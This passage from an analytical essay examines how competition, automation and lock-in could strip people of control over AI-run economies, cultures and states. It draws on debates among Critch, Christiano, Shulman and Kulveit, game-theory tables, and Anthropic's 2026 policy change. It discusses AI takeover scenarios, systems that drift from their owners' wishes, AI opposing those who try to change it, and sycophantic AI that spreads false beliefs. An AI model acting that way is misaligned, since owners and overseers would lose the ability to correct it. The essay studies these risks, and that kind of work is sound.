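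Companies with large market shares can stay inefficient for years, and customers sometimes reject automation. Both would make the process slower than in the story, where companies adopt the most efficient method almost as soon as it exists. The delay might give governments time to act, but it would not remove the competitive pressure.

### Which decision harms the shareholders?

In the comments on Critch's post, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI alignment, objected that the systems in these stories are simply misaligned with their owners. Critch asked which decision showed this. Paul Christiano, who had published two failure stories of his own two years earlier, instead asked Critch to describe what an aligned automated chief executive would decide as its company stopped benefiting people.

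Christiano agreed that competition makes companies produce and invest a great deal, but argued that it does not determine what happens to the proceeds. An aligned company could automate completely, trade as fast as its rivals and still spend its wealth as its shareholders wished. If drinking water ran short, its AI should work as hard to secure water for the shareholders as it does to supply the company's factories. If the AI saw a catastrophe coming, it should explain the danger to the board.

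Critch's answer was that the board makes the crucial decision, while the AI follows its instructions throughout. At first the automated chief executive regularly checks in with the board, which corrects its course. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to strike a bargain, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

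Christiano did not accept that such a system is aligned. In his view, a system that keeps its owner satisfied day to day while drifting from what the owner really wants is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. So is a system that takes its owner's property and will not return it on request unless the owner checks in every day.

Critch sees alignment as a matter of degree, in which small imperfections accumulate. Multiplying 1 by itself a million times still gives 1, but doing the same with 0.9999 gives practically zero. This is a fair warning against treating "nearly aligned" as "aligned". However, the arithmetic applies only if nobody corrects the errors along the way, and an aligned system should help its owner correct them.

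Another participant suggested that the disagreement depends on how much work a check-in takes. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned, and competition removes the check-in. If it takes a large share of the effort that went into training the system, the board has an alignment problem it cannot spare the effort to fix.

The check-in argument is a better test than the Production Web of whether competition can remove control from the owners of obedient systems. The companies in the Production Web are misaligned as well as competitive, since Critch describes their true objectives as opaque networks of parameters, tuned for productive business practices. The scenario therefore doesn't settle whether competition alone would be enough.

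### The check-in decision as a game

Suppose two companies are each worth 10 to their shareholders if both keep their check-ins. If only one company drops them, it works faster and takes business worth 4 from its rival. Dropping check-ins also costs a company's own shareholders 2, because its AI makes some decisions that the board would have rejected. In the table, the first number is the company's payoff and the second is its rival's.

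| | Rival keeps check-ins | Rival drops check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps check-ins** | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| **Company drops check-ins** | 12, 6 | 8, 8 |

Each company gains 2 by dropping its check-ins, whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop them, and each ends up with 8 instead of 10. Critch is right that this can happen even when neither AI disobeys anyone.

This outcome depends on the numbers, though. If the AI's unchecked decisions cost shareholders 5 rather than 2, dropping the check-ins would leave a company 1 worse off whatever its rival did, and both boards would keep them. Christiano's aligned chief executive helps by warning the board how large the cost is. But the warning protects only people whose losses the board counts. If unchecked decisions pollute a river that no shareholder uses, the damage does not appear in the table.

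Now suppose the companies can sign a binding contract under which a company that drops its check-ins pays the other 3:

| | Rival keeps check-ins | Rival drops check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps check-ins** | 10, 10 | 9, 9 |
| **Company drops check-ins** | 9, 9 | 8, 8 |

Each company is now better off keeping the check-ins, whatever its rival does. Any payment above 2 would have this effect, so the penalty need not be severe. But the companies need a way to verify that check-ins take place, and a court willing to enforce the contract. A third company that has not signed could still take business from both.

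Companies that compete for a long time might manage without a contract, much as pricing programs can keep prices high without one. Suppose each board threatens to drop its check-ins permanently if the other does. If γ is the weight a board gives to the next round relative to the present one, keeping the check-ins pays when

10 / (1 − γ) ≥ 12 + 8γ / (1 − γ)

This holds if γ is at least 0.5. The threat fails if boards cannot see what their rivals are doing, or if a brief lead can put a rival out of business.

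Kosoy thought aligned AI could solve much of the cooperation problem itself. Owners could ask their systems to design new ones that cooperate better. Even an uncooperative system would have a reason to modify itself to cooperate better if it saw a small chance that its peers would do the same. In the example, the two companies' systems might draft the contract and work out how to verify it. Kosoy called this plausible but not certain, and wanted more research. But boards might give up their check-ins before they had systems that could negotiate such agreements.

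### How much does it cost to keep people in control?

Christiano also argued that looking after people costs so little that it would hardly put anyone at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose the average investor saves 99% of their income and another saves 95%. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the second investor's share would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the fall is about 31%. A society could therefore spend a good deal on human needs for a very long time without losing most of its influence.

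Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run but expected the danger to come earlier. Suppose two rival cultures both want to preserve human values, and a group within one of them favours efficiency over everything else. The group makes its culture more productive, so the rival tolerates a similar group to keep up. Critch argued that because the two groups share a simple aim, they can cooperate with each other more easily than their cultures can.

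Christiano asked why an American manufacturer would give its methods to a Chinese one, since it would lose out to an American manufacturer that sold them, and selling them would also benefit the United States. Critch replied that automated companies might strike deals that benefited both sides, and planned to address the remaining confusions in another post. The exchange gave no concrete example of the most important step in the argument, in which competition between companies leads to cooperation against people.

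The researcher Carl Shulman doubted that governments would allow unrestrained competition. He argued that a few powers control much of the world economy and already regulate companies for reasons far less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that it was likely to kill them along with everybody else. With so few parties involved, they could feasibly reach an agreement, unless AI first allowed small companies or countries to match the great powers. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, but thought this unlikely.

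Critch nevertheless saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction this century through a race between cultures to give up control, compared with about 3% for a world takeover by a single power. These are personal estimates, and Critch said both had fallen over the previous three years.

Christiano and Shulman's replies are more convincing against the risk of extinction than against a loss of control that leaves owners rich. Aligned systems would have strong reason to help their owners avoid extinction, but shareholders might keep receiving dividends from companies they no longer understood. People without shares would have no claim on the profits, and could also lose the influence they now have over culture and the state as workers and citizens.

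### Anthropic's pause commitment

AI developers face a similar decision when safety work would delay a model and their rivals may not wait. In September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

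This is direct evidence that competition can lead a developer to weaken a promise without any AI system wanting the change. But Anthropic acted in anticipation, and acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Anthropic (2026) also gives reasons other than competition: its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had acted slowly, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. A company also has an interest in blaming its rivals for a decision that helps its own business.

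The old promise was weaker than it looked. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that a footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, the earlier advocate of tool AI, led the rewrite and accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. The company kept its existing safeguards, and in April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

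The new policy also contains something like the agreement in the two-company game. Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety measures, and to delay its own models until it can, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for having contained catastrophic risk. It makes a similar promise to delay if it has a clear lead. However, no rival has signed anything, no court will impose a penalty, and Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions hold.

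Rivals can also copy each other's safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so since 2023. They worry that some companies will now use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, though, they prefer Anthropic's open admission to a promise it would not have kept.

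Anthropic's change concerns a promise about future models. A developer that held back a finished model because it failed safety tests would show that competition doesn't force the release of every model. But if the model's fault was disobedience, the developer might lose little business, because customers have good reason to avoid an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. A harder test of Critch's argument would be whether a developer held back an obedient model that customers wanted and that made it easier for them to stop supervising their own companies.

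## Why might economies, cultures and states stop serving people?

Companies and governments treat people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove this dependence. Their argument makes six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
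2. People keep them in line deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on each other, so trouble in one makes the others worse.
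6. If they all drift together, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, which Kulveit and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe.

Economies, cultures and states could stop serving people even if nobody wants them to. A manager wants lower costs, a minister wants to keep up with a rival country, and AI systems do what they ask. Critch's Production Web describes a similar process among companies, and Kulveit and colleagues extend the idea to culture and government.

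### Wages and spending

Wages give people influence as well as a living, because companies compete to make what people want to buy. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a widespread prediction among economists that once AI can do every economically valuable task better than people, the share of income that pays for work will fall steeply as AI gets cheaper. The rest would go to owners of capital, who are far fewer than workers.

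Companies may replace workers with AI even though unemployed people make poor customers, because each company bears only part of the lost sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models this incentive. Suppose ten equal companies sell to the same workers, who spend half their wages on the companies' products. One company replaces a worker who earns $100 a day with AI that costs $70, and saves $30. The worker now spends $50 less, but all ten companies share that loss, so the company that replaced the worker loses only $5 in sales. It comes out $25 ahead, while the ten companies together are $20 worse off. In the model, giving workers a share of the profits narrows this gap between private and common interest but never closes it.

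Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than before but control a shrinking share of the economy. If an economy grows from 100 to 3,000 while ordinary people's income doubles from 60 to 120, their share falls from 60% to 4%, and few companies need to care what they want. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure what they need to live, which could happen if automated companies outbid them for land and energy. If the price of everything people buy rose fivefold, an income of 120 would buy only what 24 used to.

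It is debatable whether a relative loss of influence is a catastrophe by itself. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett points out that the aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution and few people now regret it. The comparison is reassuring only if whoever gains power keeps protecting those who lost it.

### Ideas that no longer need people

Ideas have spread from person to person, so an idea that ruined or killed the people who held it tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit on harmful ideas weakens once AI systems write much of what people read, keep people company and increasingly pass ideas to one another. A belief could then spread even if it harmed every human who held it.

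*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum critique, accepts that this safeguard would weaken but predicts that people will keep control of culture as its customers, because AI systems will produce what people want to read if people have most of the money. Jan Kulveit replied that culture largely determines what people want. His example was anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose owners have almost no economic power but influence right-wing debate in the United States, including Elon Musk's opinions.

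Another commenter thought that a little money might be enough to defend human interests. If 1% of the resources spent on AI-written content can make it about as engaging as possible, the other 99% adds little influence, and people can choose whichever message they prefer. The field experiments on feeds don't settle whether this is right, because they didn't change the surrounding culture.

### A state that lives on AI profits

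States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that no longer needs them to a rentier state, which gets its income from a resource such as oil and depends less on its citizens' work.

Suppose a state taxes wages and profits at 30%. It spends 3 units on schools and clinics. Without them, wages would be 20% lower. AI then doubles the size of the economy but takes over most of the work.

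| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 10 |
| Profits | 40 | 190 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 60 |
| Saved by closing schools and clinics | 3 | 3 |
| Tax lost by closing them | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| **Net gain from closing them** | **−0.6** | **2.4** |

Before AI, even a government that cared only about money would keep the schools and clinics open. After AI, it would close them even though it had twice the revenue and could easily afford them. In this example, the government switches to closing them when wages fall below 50.

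Citizens also lose the power to refuse. Before automation, if half the workers went on strike for a year, the state would lose at least 9 of its 30 in revenue. After automation, it would lose 1.5 of 60. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and a state loses that check if it replaces them with an automated force that obeys its commanders.

A government that wants to win elections has another reason to keep the schools open, and it will do so if it values the votes at more than 2.4. But schools and clinics no longer pay for themselves, so they now depend entirely on the vote. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) therefore urges governments to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

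That paper overstates its case by describing most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich countries whose citizens have little say in government, so their disempowerment is closer to relative than absolute. Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, shows that resource income need not cause either kind of disempowerment.

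### How one loss leads to another

Each of these systems can make up for failures in the others. If wages disappear, the state can tax profits and send people money. If the state neglects its citizens, newspapers and protest movements can put pressure on it. But each of these remedies relies on a system that may itself be weakening. People who live on state payments depend on a government that no longer needs their work, and they vote on the basis of news and advice that AI increasingly supplies. The companies that profit from automation can also lobby for rules that favour it.

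*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why the links between economies, cultures and states should only pull them away from serving people. All three start out serving people fairly well, so they might equally help keep each other that way. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that the most worrying possibility starts in culture, with the spread of a belief that people should hand power to AI as fast as possible. The author agreed that ordinary economic competition could spread such a belief, but saw this as pressure to rely on misaligned AI rather than as a separate danger.

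### Owners, taxpayers and voters

Several critics doubt that everyone would lose power. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to their owners, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* observes that these owners are human. Even if AI systems did earn wages, copies are cheap to make, so competition might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. On this view, automation would concentrate power to an extreme degree in a few people. The author guesses that humanity as a whole losing power with alignment solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

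Kulveit responded that ownership protects people less than it seems to. Drawing on an essay by Beren Millidge, he argued that it is hard to hold a steady share of an economy that technology is rapidly transforming. Property also depends on a state to enforce it. The critic objected that this is already true. Another participant replied that someone who loses their savings now can still work, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

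David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that a small group of people might end up legally owning a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's while producing and deciding nothing. He thought it unclear whether anyone would keep respecting their property rights, but did not consider the loss of those rights inevitable, since keeping people alive would be very cheap.

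Titles can outlast power in the same way. Kulveit mentioned that Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, though the king has almost no say over it. Another commenter pointed out that British kings lost their power through force and the threat of it, rather than through gradual, unnoticed change. Charles I was beheaded and James II was overthrown, and later monarchs gave way with those examples in mind. The closest parallel would be a violent AI takeover in some countries followed by surrender in others.

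The disagreement is partly about whom an aligned system serves. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the institution, and its officials to end up approving decisions they no longer make. In Kulveit's view, if the AI served the president personally, the country would be on its way to a dictatorship. The critic asks why officials would not notice and change the system's instructions. Like Shulman, the critic expects honest AI advisers to warn the few people in charge. The co-author thought leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century and their AI then does as it likes.

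The critic also tried to build the most convincing version of the scenario. People prefer AI that flatters them and their political side, so companies stop selling AI that tells unwelcome truths, and eventually deceive themselves as well. As a result, nobody gets the warning, even though no system seeks power. The critic found this more persuasive than expected, though still not very likely. The scenario fits the evidence that people rate sycophantic chatbots more highly. However, customers who check an AI's work will want accuracy, which may make the AI more honest in general.

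Citizens who own little would have to rely on politics for protection. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents, argues that people will still be able to elect representatives and to regulate and tax AI. It adds that taxes may distort the behaviour of AI systems less than that of people, because AI may have no desire for leisure. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* casts doubt on this protection by arguing that democracies redistribute partly because national power depends on a strong economy. If citizens no longer made the economy strong, the state would lose that self-interested reason to redistribute, and elections would have to provide the incentive instead.

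Like Christiano and Shulman's replies to Critch, these arguments are more reassuring for owners than for everyone else.

### Small harms and a sudden shock

In gradual disempowerment, institutions can run smoothly without serving people. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different danger, in which institutions become fragile and then stop running. Under its "accumulative" hypothesis, many AI-related harms, none of them existential, weaken society's ability to recover until some event causes a collapse that society cannot reverse. Under the usual, "decisive" hypothesis, a single superintelligent system causes the catastrophe.

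If a society can absorb a shock of size 10, and five separate harms each reduce that capacity by 1.5, its capacity falls to 2.5 and a shock of size 3 will overwhelm it. Kasirzadeh adds that the harms amplify one another. For example, errors by one AI system become inputs to the next, and distrust makes every other problem harder to fix.

The paper illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth. Convincing fakes have polluted public debate, and surveillance has made people afraid to speak. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots follow, old disinformation turns groups against each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

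| | Gradual disempowerment | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Final state** | Working institutions that people don't control | Collapse |
| **Sudden shock** | Not needed | Needed |
| **Human intent** | Ordinary aims such as profit and security | These, plus propaganda, crime and a planned attack |
| **AI intent** | Not needed | Not needed, though some systems may plan manipulation or attacks |

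Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. That explains why a collapse could be global, but not why people could never rebuild. The scenario also depends heavily on the cyberattack, so it is weaker evidence that unintended harms can be catastrophic even if nobody exploits them.

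### Where is the resistance?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts contain only reinforcing feedback, in which harm leads to more harm while the public looks on. He argues that they leave out conflict and collective choice, which have repeatedly changed the course of technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike and demanded protection from AI. The next people to lose their jobs may be skilled professionals, who could be better at organising.

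Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger traditions of job protection and social security than the United States, while China's Communist Party can control both the technology and the public discussion of it. A worldwide slide would have to happen despite these differences. He even thinks the largest disruption could come before superhuman AI does. He calls this a "social singularity", a break in social life that people cause because they expect superhuman AI, and that changes how AI develops or prevents its arrival.

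"Only" is slightly too strong, because Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk includes partial recoveries and her account mentions resistance. But in that account, governments respond to citizens' resistance to surveillance with more surveillance, so even resistance makes the problem worse, much as Jedlička complains. He also acknowledges that Kulveit and colleagues briefly mention revolt, which they expect AI-assisted security forces to contain.

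Much depends on whether people can resist without the influence they are trying to defend. Let *x* be the fraction of its original influence that the public still has. Suppose AI removes 5% of what remains each year, and a backlash recovers 4% of what people have lost:

next *x* = *x* − 0.05*x* + 0.04(1 − *x*)

Influence then settles at about 44%. But strikes work only while employers need workers. If the backlash weakens along with people's influence, the last term becomes 0.04*x*(1 − *x*), and influence falls towards zero. People then keep some influence only if the backlash is stronger than the erosion. If the coefficient is 0.10 instead of 0.04, influence settles at 50%.

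Jedlička's historical cases come from times when employers and states still needed people, and he notes that the early machine-breakers had little lasting effect. The cases support the view that people will resist, and perhaps that resistance will matter most if it comes early. He concedes that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order, that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and that his framework is not a predictive model.

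### Has AI started to replace workers?

American workers' share of business income is at its lowest in a series that goes back to 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Most of the fall happened too early for recent AI to have caused it, so the record low is weaker support for Kulveit and colleagues than it may seem. Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) puts the share at 66.2% at the end of 1960 and mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Barr, a Federal Reserve official, dates the start of the decline to 2001.

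US workers' share of income has averaged about 55.6% in the 2020s. Even if AI had caused the whole difference between that average and the latest figure, it would explain only 2.8 of the 13.4 points lost since 1960. McGeever (2026), in *US workers’ share of GDP at an all-time low*, lists weaker bargaining power, technological change and globalisation as the main causes of the long decline. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports that the economist Gregory Daco thinks even the recent productivity gains came before AI's effects.

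Wages can rise even as workers' share of income falls. If an economy grows from 100 to 130 and workers' total pay grows from 60 to 68.6, their pay rises by 14% while their share drops from 60% to 52.8%. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies, technology that lowered labour's share would raise wages. That estimate assumes competitive markets. If companies take a larger share because they face less competition, wages are likely to fall.

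Employment figures are just as hard to interpret. UA.News' *Labor’s share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%*, which summarises a Fortune article, reports that American employers created 584,000 jobs in 2025, down from 2 million in 2024, and only 29,000 in September 2026. But the number of foreign-born workers has fallen by 1.1–1.4 million since January 2025, which one researcher links to stricter immigration policy. Unemployment was 4.2% in September, far below what mass replacement of workers by AI would produce.

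These figures are weak evidence for or against the prediction. Workers still receive more than half of business income, so the American economy clearly depends on them, but Kulveit and colleagues are predicting what happens after AI becomes much more capable. There is a little more evidence on consumer demand. McGeever notes that rising asset prices have kept Americans spending even as hiring slowed, which suggests that asset owners can partly replace wage earners as customers. A stronger test would be whether wages and employment fall first in the occupations where AI is most capable, while output there keeps growing. To test the claim about states, researchers would also need to check whether governments spend less on citizens as taxes on wages provide a smaller share of revenue.

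## Can unintended harm become permanent if no system resists correction?

People can reverse many of the unintended harms that AI systems cause. A company can retrain a ranker, and a regulator can ban a pricing program. Sceptics conclude that unintended harm becomes an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, only if an AI system resists correction.

Some argue that if a harmful system doesn't defend itself, people will eventually notice the harm and fix or replace the system. Competition and lobbying may delay this for decades, but not forever. In their view, the harm can be permanent only if something keeps stopping people from correcting it, as an AI system that seeks power would.

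### Five ways to get stuck

In Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, AI systems that pursue measurable proxies gradually take control of society's direction. Christiano says little about why people couldn't regain control. Sam Clarke's *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020) proposes five mechanisms of lock-in, the point after which nobody can correct a harmful arrangement. A forum commenter later replied that none of these mechanisms would plausibly make misaligned AI an existential catastrophe unless the AI sought power.

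| Mechanism | Clarke's example | The commenter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives and collective action | A police chief keeps a biased prediction program because dropping it could raise reported crime and hurt the chief's career | No reason to expect the problem to be much worse in centuries than it is now |
| Regulatory capture | Facebook spent $17 million on lobbying in the United States as regulators tried to rein it in | The trouble is bad owners, not misaligned AI |
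| Genuine ambiguity | People still argue about whether capitalism is good in the long run | As for short-term incentives |
| Dependency and deskilling | Medical and law schools close because AI does the work | Explains why AI stays, but not why harmful AI stays |
| Opposition | AI systems undermine people who try to change them | Assumes power-seeking |

Clarke concedes part of this. He argues that the first three mechanisms delay a repair, while dependency and opposition could make the harm permanent. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, also put most weight on those two. By resisting correction, the sceptic means opposition by AI systems, so much of the remaining case for permanent harm rests on dependency.

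Christiano largely agreed with the commenter. He sees catastrophic versions of Part I as a form of misaligned power-seeking, which he thinks is the main way the problem would become permanent. Without power-seeking, bad measurement might still keep people from using AI to improve things like government, where results take a long time to show. He compares that to the failings of the education system and calls it a missed opportunity, not an existential risk in itself.

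Carl Shulman had earlier complained that the wording of both stories misled readers into imagining a catastrophe without robot armies. As he understood the stories, AI systems end up controlling or creating the military forces that matter, and people could not regain control even if they united. Christiano agreed that a takeover would follow, perhaps within about a year of things going wrong. He had described the period before the takeover because people could still have prevented it then.

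Shulman also doubted that a halfway outcome would last. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo harms such as feeds optimized for clicks. People who had lost the power to do that would soon lose nearly all control. The best-known story of catastrophe by proxy is therefore weaker support than many readers have assumed for the idea that harm can become permanent without power-seeking.

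### Does dependence prevent repair?

Clarke compares AI to electricity. If researchers found that electricity would make the long-term future worse, Clarke argues, people would modify the grid and try to discredit the research, but they would be very unlikely to give up electric power. The commenter replies that they wouldn't need to, because people who depend on AI can still retrain it, just as people who depend on electricity can still replace a coal plant.

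Dependence on a system makes it more expensive to replace. Suppose a harmful system costs society 2 units a year. If replacing it costs 10, the change pays for itself in five years, and a government that plans ten years ahead will replace it. If society has reorganised itself around the system and replacement now costs 100, the same government will leave it in place. If the harm later grows beyond 10 units a year, replacement becomes worthwhile again. In this example, dependence delays replacement, possibly for a very long time, but the harm becomes permanent only if people lose the ability to replace the system or if the damage is irreversible.

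Deskilling could remove that ability. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that an organisation can have legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it very hard to switch off because the organisation has no other way to provide an essential service. Switching off one machine may also leave the wider process running on other companies' systems. Independent backups, staff who still know the work and practised switchovers reduce the disruption from switching a system off. A society that paid for these would be well protected against Clarke's fourth mechanism, though competition gives each company a reason to spend less on them.

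### Noticing that something is wrong

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a forum post, offers an encouraging precedent. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient method for solving a large class of optimisation problems. He later used it to plan his own diet. The computer's first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet.

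Dantzig could see at a glance that the menu was absurd, but people judge the state of a whole society largely from statistics, news and advice. AI systems could make all of these look better without improving anything else. Clarke expects the figures for health, security and life satisfaction to look excellent in such a world, because the systems optimise them.

Police departments have already had a version of this problem with human staff. Many in the United States use CompStat, a system that tracks crime and influences officers' pay and promotion. Clarke reports that in one year New York's recorded crime was down 80%, but officers told researchers in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. Clarke worries that machine-learning systems will be harder to question. Shah replied that such systems are easier to inspect than human brains, though a single system that replaced a whole institution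 would probably be harder to understand than the institution was.

A system can distort the figures without planning to prevent its own correction. Clarke imagines an AI police service that tries to minimise the complaints it receives before the end of each day. It would have no reason to run a long campaign persuading the public that complaining is pointless, but it might give better protection to people who don't complain.

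The evidence on how easily people lose their judgement is mixed. Experiments with social media feeds found small effects on political attitudes. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs in conversations with Claude, and acted on them, rated those conversations more highly than average. Neither result shows that a society could overlook a steep decline in its health or freedom. For the harm to become permanent, such a decline would have to stay hidden until repair was impossible, which is most plausible when the damage appears long after its cause.

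### Fossil fuels and YouTube

YouTube's recommender originally maximised clicks, but the company later changed it to learn from viewers' feedback. The commenter thinks changes like this are a better guide to how hard AI would be to repair than the difficulty of banning social media, because people can improve a harmful system without abolishing it.

YouTube was an easy case, though. The company could change its own software without waiting for anyone else, and it had a reason to, since clickbait makes viewers trust a site less. Fossil fuels are a harder case because a country that gives up coal has to replace its power stations and pay for them itself, while everyone shares the benefit to the climate. Five oil companies have spent €251 million since 2010 lobbying the European Union, according to Clarke. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, warns that AI may strengthen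 this "carbon lock-in" by making polluting industries slightly more efficient, which would prolong them.

How hard an AI system is to correct will therefore depend on who loses from the correction. Facebook's ranking program was as easy to change as YouTube's, yet Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend a fix in 2020 if it significantly reduced the interactions metric. YouTube's change also replaced one proxy with another, so it shows that companies can correct a target, but not that the new target is good enough.

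Climate change also shows a weakness in the sceptical argument, because harm can become irreversible without any system resisting correction if repair comes too late. Power stations do not resist closure, but some of their damage to the climate will outlast them. The companies in Critch's Production Web would do permanent damage in this way by using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. The sceptic can still ask why people would let the damage become permanent when they could have stopped it earlier.

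### Rivals and owners

Competition might be the reason, and the history of farming suggests that it can trap people for a long time. Clarke cites evidence that early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, though some researchers interpret it differently. Farming communities nevertheless grew larger and drove out the foragers around them. After some generations they couldn't go back, because they had too many people to feed and had probably lost too many hunting skills. Farming arguably made life worse for thousands of years, which counts against the view that a few centuries are enough to solve a collective action problem.

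AI can have a similar effect without fiercer competition. A comment on *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI* explains that if measurable goals become easier to pursue, organisations that pursue them will pull further ahead of the rest.

Another of Clarke's precedents, the colonisation of New Zealand, fits the sceptic's view better. Māori tribes that didn't trade for guns were devastated by tribes that did, so each tribe had a reason to sell land to the British. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Trade had made the Māori richer at first, and around 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. But when British and Māori aims diverged, the British broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars to keep and extend their control. Rivalry and dependence gave the British their position, which they then defended as agents with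 their own goals.

Owners can also resist correction on behalf of an AI system that does nothing to defend itself. The commenter sets this danger aside because it comes from people with bad values. That may be the right way to classify it, but the commenter is still conceding that permanent harm doesn't require an AI system that seeks power, since people who seek power might be enough.

Those people could also build systems that resist correction on their behalf. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States might guarantee that its AI will never help it trample on other states. One idea is that each AI system would refuse to help build a successor unless the successor carried the same guarantee. The paper warns that somebody could use this technique to lock in malicious or badly chosen principles. It would be hard to make the refusal last through many generations of systems,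 but if it lasted, the resistance would come from deliberate design rather than from a goal that emerged by accident in training.

### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to compare a proxy that never changes with one that people keep updating. In the model, people value several attributes of the world, resources are limited, and a robot maximises a proxy that counts only some of those attributes. If the robot's efforts settle at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were any higher, the robot could still reduce it and use the freed resources to increase one that counts.

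The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Neither can fall below zero, the value of the world is *x* + *y*, and limited resources mean that

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20

Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy counts only happiness. If both start at 3, the robot might take this route:

| Happiness | Beauty | Total value |
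|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first there are spare resources, so happiness rises without any loss of beauty. After that, each gain in happiness reduces beauty by more than the one before. If beauty could fall to −10, the robot would keep going, and the total would drop to about −5.7 while happiness rose by less than 0.1.

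Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition under which optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually causes arbitrarily great harm, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for any level of value, the states that reach that level within the resource limit form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any one direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level.

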